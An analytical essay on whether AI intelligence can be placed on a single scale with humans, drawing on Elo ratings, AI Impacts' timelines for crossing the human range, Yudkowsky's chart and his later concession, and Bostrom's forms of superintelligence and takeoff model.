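Chess has a real unit, the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a beginner has a rating of about 800, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and the best program had 3558 in July 2020. With a gap of 676, the best human would expect to score about 2% of the available points against the program. The comparison is rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different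 opponents. By these figures, the distance from beginner to champion is about three times the distance from champion to machine. The champion is well to the right of the beginner, as Hofstadter would expect, and the machine is further right still, as Yudkowsky would expect. Nobody knows how much higher chess ratings could go.

### Similar brains, different results

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, challenged the inference that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because human brains are similar. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A hobbyist whose homemade car is almost as fast as the slowest of them would have little reason to expect it to catch up with the fastest soon. A rocket car slowed by a broken fuel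 tank already contains nearly all the design work needed for high speed, and a mechanic could mend it in an afternoon. Getting from the first crawling cars to rocket cars took about two centuries.

A dull person's brain may resemble the broken rocket car, and an early AI the homemade one. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection gradually removes them. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from this balance, people would vary widely even if better brains were hard to design. Grace adds that a dead brain looks much like a living one, yet AI reached the level of a dead person long ago and did not quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most. Grace replied that she chose the example to show that brains can look alike and still differ in something important. Her argument removes a reason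 to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

Similar designs can also perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies are nearly identical. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and effort may account for much of this, so these figures don't show how much raw ability varies.

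Ranking minds that differ along many dimensions on a single line requires choosing what to measure and in what units. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried brain size relative to body size in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). On one such index a mouse scores 0.5, a chimp 2.5 and a human 7.5. The chimp is closer to the mouse by subtraction, with gaps of 2 and 5, but closer to the human by ratio, because the chimp's score is five times the mouse's and the human's is three times the chimp's.

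The choice of task matters just as much. In *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a rationalist discussion, one participant argued that the gap in chess ability between world champion Magnus Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one. Another suspected that people differ greatly at specifically human activities, such as writing fiction, and much less at tasks animals also do, such as solving mazes. A chart based on mazes would therefore place people close together, as Yudkowsky's does, while one based on fiction would spread them out, as Hofstadter's does.

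### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to get from weak to excellent human performance at several tasks. Besides the chess study, its estimates appear in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), which concerns a test of labeling photographs.

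| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Above the best human, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Labeling photographs | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 years |

The early figures are uncertain, because AI Impacts could find no good source for the chess ratings of the 1950s and the first Go programs did not play in tournaments. But even if the figures are off by a few years, progress still took decades, rather than coming in the sudden jump that many readers expected from the chart. Chess fits that expectation especially badly, since the first complete program already played about as well as a human beginner and programs took another 49 years to cross the human range. Progress on photographs fits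 it better, since computers took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

Go can support either side of the debate over how quickly AI crosses the human range, depending on the starting date. In 1997 the best program beat an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander once cited this rapid progress on Slate Star Codex as evidence for Yudkowsky, but Grace's longer record later changed his mind.

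Board games may be a misleading test, because human brains did not evolve to play them. Alexander compares a person playing chess to a child who has a powerful computer that runs only Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak human players might then be close to the worst possible, which would make the human range look wide. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the brain is badly suited to abstract work. But driving relies on vision and movement, which evolution refined, and in 2017 Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

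These were also narrow programs, and AI Impacts allows that general intelligence might behave differently. General models have recently improved much faster at some games than those programs did at chess. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that even the best models struggled at first with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but that six months later they won more than nine runs in ten. Those runs were at the easiest difficulty, and the win rate doesn't show how the models compare with human players.

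### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that the distance came to about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He said AI had arguably only reached the village idiot's level with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

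Those two remarks imply different starting points. GPT-3 came out in 2020, five years before the exchange, but GPT-4o was little more than a year old at the time. If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it had barely begun the crossing to Einstein's when Yudkowsky conceded that the crossing was slow.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considered the chart the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his allies had been badly wrong about AI, and complained that they had never publicly reckoned with the error. Another participant replied that the original post was about how much room there is above humans, which recent models can't settle. Shlegeris agreed and called his own reading sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he didn't need to take anything back. Yudkowsky said the mistake was about how long AI would take to go from "apparently a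 village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't thought either of them was discussing the space above humans.

Five years is short beside the history of AI, but long compared with what many rationalists expected. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" rise as one taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was describing an AI that suddenly pulls far ahead of everything else, which has not happened, so the prediction is still open. But a participant who had worked at MIRI remembered understanding him to mean that AI would go from being nearly useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. The years in which chatbots and coding assistants have been useful don't match that expectation.

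Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had won a bet on the subject. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Since 16 is twice 8, a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster, while a failure would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

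Christiano had said beforehand that such a result would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said that the bet didn't bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", and that seems right. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely. The result shows that AI overtook most gifted teenagers sooner than Christiano expected, but the bet did not cover how long AI would take to get from a dull person's level to theirs.

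Several rationalists defended the chart by arguing that current models are a special case. One suggested that a machine can make up for mediocre intelligence with massive knowledge. On this view, extra knowledge improves performance more slowly than extra intelligence would, so AI moves through the human range slowly even if the range is narrow. The evidence was that people learn from far fewer examples. A person gets much better at chess or Go over a thousand games, while a program hardly improves. Another answered that developers have never tried hard to fix this, because a program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost. Game-playing networks are also far smaller than brains, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data.

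A related defense is that language models learn by imitating human text. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people, so developers could quickly train a model to write like one. Text that would teach a model to think like Einstein is scarce, which explains why progress might slow near the human level. A critic replied that the usual measures of performance had kept rising steadily. Some defenders went further and said that language models aren't generally intelligent, so the chart remains untested. They may be right, but if a system counts as a test of the chart only once it crosses the human range quickly, no evidence could count against the chart.

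### The uneven models of 2026

By late 2026, models were solving problems whose answers appear in no human text. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-open problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Knowledge of existing methods surely helped, as it helps any mathematician, but the models could not have looked these answers up. Models may still need more examples than people do, but that no longer supports describing them as dull minds with good memories.

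The same generation of models fell short at office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the same standards as people's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, including two newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's researchers are a demanding comparison, and a model that fails to match them may still do better than most people would.

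Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, make AI look more capable. Benchmark designers often calibrate tests against earlier AI instead of people, and prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test, as schools train students for college entrance exams.

Even the order of the models changes with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

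The business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning general intelligence with uneven abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the same pattern "strange intelligence" and expect it to last, because AI systems are built so differently from brains. They also warn against reading too much into a failure. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because of it. By the same reasoning, neither Epoch's results nor the models' proofs are enough to rank the models below or above humans.

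One could still average the abilities and mark a single point on Yudkowsky's line. Alexander considered this for self-driving cars, which have faster reflexes than people but cope worse with ice, and found it surprising that such averages so often land inside the human range. A Slate Star Codex reader had a good explanation, which was that people only compare themselves with computers on tasks where both have a chance. Nobody holds a human-machine contest in compiling spreadsheets. Choosing different tasks would change the average, and therefore the date at which AI passed the village idiot.

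AI therefore takes longer to cross the human range in some abilities than in others. In mathematics, it went from Olympiad gold to open research problems in little more than a year, close to what the chart led people to expect. In everyday research office work, it had not reached the level of a competent employee by November 2026.

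## Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence is vague, so chapter 3 of his 2014 book describes three forms it could take. A superintelligence could think much faster than a person, consist of many minds working together, or think in a better way. Faster thinking is the easiest to define and measure. Better thinking would matter most, but there is no unit for measuring it, and Bostrom relies on analogies to argue for it.

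### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but at least hundreds of times faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of someone's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do eight million hours of thinking in an eight-hour working day. That is about 913 years without a break, which Bostrom rounds up to a millennium. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to do as much.

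Such speeds seem possible because the brain's parts are slow. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, or ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at 120 meters per second or less, and light travels 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed also limits size. If a signal has to cross a mind and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain can't be larger than 0.11 cubic meters, but a computer could be as big as a dwarf planet.

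These figures compare individual components rather than whole minds. A computer needs many cycles to simulate one neuron firing, and a brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once. When Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputers were only beginning to match plausible estimates of the brain's computing power, and the leading one used almost a million times as much energy as a brain.

A fast mind would also find the outside world slow. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup's half-second fall would seem to last nearly an hour and a half. At a million times human speed, it would experience the wait for a message to reach the other side of the planet as being as long as a flight there is for us. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds to prefer digital work and to live close together. He also wonders whether a human-like mind could think for thousands of years without going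 mad or running out of memory.

In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, mentions a related objection from Kevin Kelly. He thinks faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. If experiments that nobody can hurry take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would finish the project only ten times sooner. This limit is serious in biology but much smaller in mathematics.

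Wilks doubts that speed makes a program more intelligent. He thinks recognizing patterns depends on a large, well-indexed memory, and that engineers can always get more speed by running processors in parallel. But many algorithms can't run in parallel, because each step needs the result of the one before. Yudkowsky's ratio partly supports Wilks, because it counts processing speed as a resource. An emulation of a person would achieve the same number of bits per computing step at any speed. Bostrom considers the faster copy far superior, because it gets more done before any deadline.

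### Many minds together

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organization "across many very general domains". Companies and universities already work this way on a smaller scale. They do best on problems that people can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain.

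Bostrom sets a high threshold for collective superintelligence, and increasing the world's population by half would not meet it. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one scientist of Einstein's caliber appears for every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

Large groups lose some of this advantage to coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. People also compete for status and withhold information. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Grace observes that organizations are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, an employee can react at once, but the company as a whole relies on procedures it worked out months or years earlier. Copies of a program could avoid some of these problems, since they could share a single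 goal and meet every hour to pool everything they had learned.

700,000 Einsteins might not make 700,000 times as many discoveries. Phil Goetz, a member of Grace's reading group, counted significant advances using four lists. He found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals grew by about the same factor, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too, so total output had barely changed. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community can't absorb what they produce.

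A participant who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had become harder. The first graphene experiment was fairly easy and won a Nobel Prize. Soon a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets with wires in exact positions, which was "insanely hard". Goetz's figures also seem to imply that science would advance as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the participant doubted. This is a good reply, and lists of great discoveries are also a poor measure of total output, because people tend to pick out a few highlights from each period however much work was done in it.

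Even steep diminishing returns would leave MegaEarth far ahead. Suppose output only doubles each time the number of researchers grows tenfold. A millionfold increase is six tenfold increases, so MegaEarth would discover 64 times as much per year as we do and get through a century of our progress in about 19 months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly claims that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. But if Goetz is right that extra researchers add almost nothing, MegaEarth would be little faster than Earth unless it also organized its science better.

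### A better kind of thinking

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, had already suggested that better architecture and learning algorithms might matter more than speed and memory. Nobody has met such a mind, so Bostrom explains it by comparing people with minds that lack something people have.

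Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and human trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals has a complex language or makes elaborate long-term plans. Bostrom concludes that speed and numbers can't fully explain the difference, so much of it must come from particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above these animals.

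Bostrom's other comparison is with people who have congenital amusia. They can't hum or recognize a simple tune, but they think normally in most other ways. Recognizing tunes therefore seems to need specialized circuits as well as general intelligence. Humans may lack other talents because no human brain has the circuits for them. A machine might be able to take in a large computer program as easily as people take in a visual scene.

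The comparison with animals shows that minds can be much worse than ours, but it doesn't prove that they can be much better. Amusia, a deficit in perceiving music, is more helpful because it suggests that some abilities depend on specific brain circuits, and it would be a strange coincidence if human brains already had every useful one.

Neither comparison provides a unit of measurement. Grace points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. She sees no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. It can only be shown through problems that one mind solves and others can't. Bostrom's example is Marcel Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal. He expects some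 problems to have parts so entangled that no number of ordinary people could solve them, but says he can't specify them all and that we may be unable even to conceive of some. He may be right, but the claim is hard to check without knowing which problems it covers.

### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks no mind could be above ours in this way. In *David Deutsch* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a brain can run any program a computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People can remove those limits with the same technology that makes the machine fast. Even a specialized circuit for mathematical insight would be a computer, so an implant that sent the same signals could replace it. An artificial general intelligence and a human could therefore run the same range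 of programs.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a rationalist discussion, quotes an earlier version of Deutsch's argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the claim is that we lack something no automation could supply, he considers it an appeal to the supernatural.

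Bostrom writes in an endnote that an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could carry out any computation, and that perhaps a gifted and docile chimpanzee could too, but neither would discover general relativity. He cares about what a mind can achieve with finite memory in a reasonable time. Human working memory holds only four or five items at once. A machine that held thousands might immediately find a connection that a person would never think to look for.

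Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons, which makes Bostrom's reply easier. If Deutsch is right, the enormous difference between apes and people lies mostly in their programs, and a machine might have a program as far above ours as ours is above an ape's. Deutsch would answer that a single jump made people able to explain anything, so there is no higher level to reach.

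Several participants in the discussion disagreed. One argued that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a quantitative limit becomes a qualitative one. Another said that with an endless notebook they could probably compute a huge value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the answer. A defender replied that Deutsch was writing about explaining things, not computing them. That is fair, but it means the proof that computers are universal doesn't show that humans can explain everything. People can't check whether they can, because they can't list the ideas that no human could have.

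Deutsch may be right that people could eventually understand anything. But his argument relies on adding hardware to people, and Bostrom expects brain implants to lag behind AI because every brain stores concepts in its own way. Until such implants exist, a machine could be far ahead of everyone alive.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method.

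By those figures, the agents worked at most 880,000 hours, or about 100 years nonstop, and less if some of them stopped early. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours.

This is mainly a case of collective intelligence. One agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century to work the same number of hours. Mathematics also suits a collective, because agents can try many approaches at once and a computer can check each step. But mathematicians have probably spent more than 440 working years on these equations, so hours alone can't explain the result. The agents may also have worked faster, known more of the literature or had better ideas, and they started from everything mathematicians had already proved. The result doesn't show quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would require solving a problem that no group of people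 could.

The sociologist of science Harry Collins responded within days in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can discover things people can't, because people lack "the endurance, the speed or the calculating power". But he thinks this works only in a closed space with fixed rules or clean data. In the 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but from data that already fitted them. Collins thinks genuine science also requires scientists to agree on what counts as data and to invent new language together. His account describes a mathematical proof well, but it's less convincing as a permanent limit, since AI models can join scientists' discussions.

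### Better in virtually every domain

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares minds domain by domain. A machine that is ahead in every domain ranks higher however the domains are weighted, so the comparison needs no common unit. He doesn't think any familiar score could show that a machine is above us. If an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, nobody would know what it could do.

But Bostrom's definition says "virtually all" domains, and a single exception removes the guarantee that the machine ranks higher under any weighting, since someone could put all the weight on that exception. Bostrom accepts trivial exceptions because he cares about abilities with economic or strategic importance, so a very fast mind that could do everything except dance a mazurka would still count. Suppose a machine scores 10 points above people in nineteen domains and 30 points below them in one. With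 equal weights, it leads by 8 points on average. People lead only if the exception gets more than a quarter of the total weight, which would be unreasonable for an ability as trivial as dancing a mazurka. However, the calculation assumes that a point means the same in every domain, so it relies on the common unit that the argument had avoided.

Today's models have a more important weakness in how they learn. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than models do. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Learning affects performance wherever the work changes. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from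 the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A model could know more medicine than any doctor and still be slow to learn a new hospital's routines, so its rank relative to the doctor depends on whether the test measures what it can already do or what it can learn.

Collectives have a similar problem. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But by 2014 he counted MegaEarth as a collective superintelligence, although nobody could have a real-time conversation with it either.

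Bostrom has a further reason not to worry much about gaps in a system's abilities, which is that the system might be able to fill them indirectly. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do by first building something else. For example, a machine that is brilliant at engineering but can't fold laundry could design one that can. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. A speed superintelligence is best at long chains of steps in which each depends on the last, while a collective is best at tasks that divide into parts or need many different skills. Quality superintelligence would be the most capable "in some vague sense", but Bostrom allows that the three may have no definite ranking. Their indirect reach is equal, since each could eventually create the others.

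Indirect reach can't place a machine above people, though, because Bostrom grants that humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build a superintelligence. They differ in how soon they would get there, which depends on how quickly a system can improve.

### Improvement as effort divided by resistance

Chapter 4 of the book models this with Bostrom's own "optimization power", which means design effort rather than Yudkowsky's bits:

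**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

Bostrom weights effort by its quality but not by its results. A skilled team that worked for a year and achieved nothing would have applied a lot of optimization power in his sense, but would score zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement, can rise or fall as the system improves. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy at first, when the corners and edges go in, then gets harder, and then gets easier again when few pieces remain.

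Suppose an AI does all its own research, and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. Bostrom expects effort to increase and recalcitrance to stay low around the human level. He therefore thinks a takeoff lasting from minutes to years is more likely than one lasting decades.

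Grace was not convinced, because a project has to supply most of its own inputs before this feedback matters much. She imagined Google making its search 10% faster. If employees spent 0.5% of their work time searching, they would save 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement would arrive barely any sooner. She also found that a surge in government funding for renewable energy around 1980 had surprisingly little visible effect on the technology's progress.

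In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Bostrom's formula can't settle this disagreement, because nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance.

The formula also needs a measure of intelligence, which Bostrom does not supply. One of Grace's readers asked how much more intelligent a computer becomes when its power doubles. It might be twice as intelligent, because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or more intelligent only by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. If computing power doubled every year, intelligence would grow exponentially by the first measure and by the same amount each year by the second.
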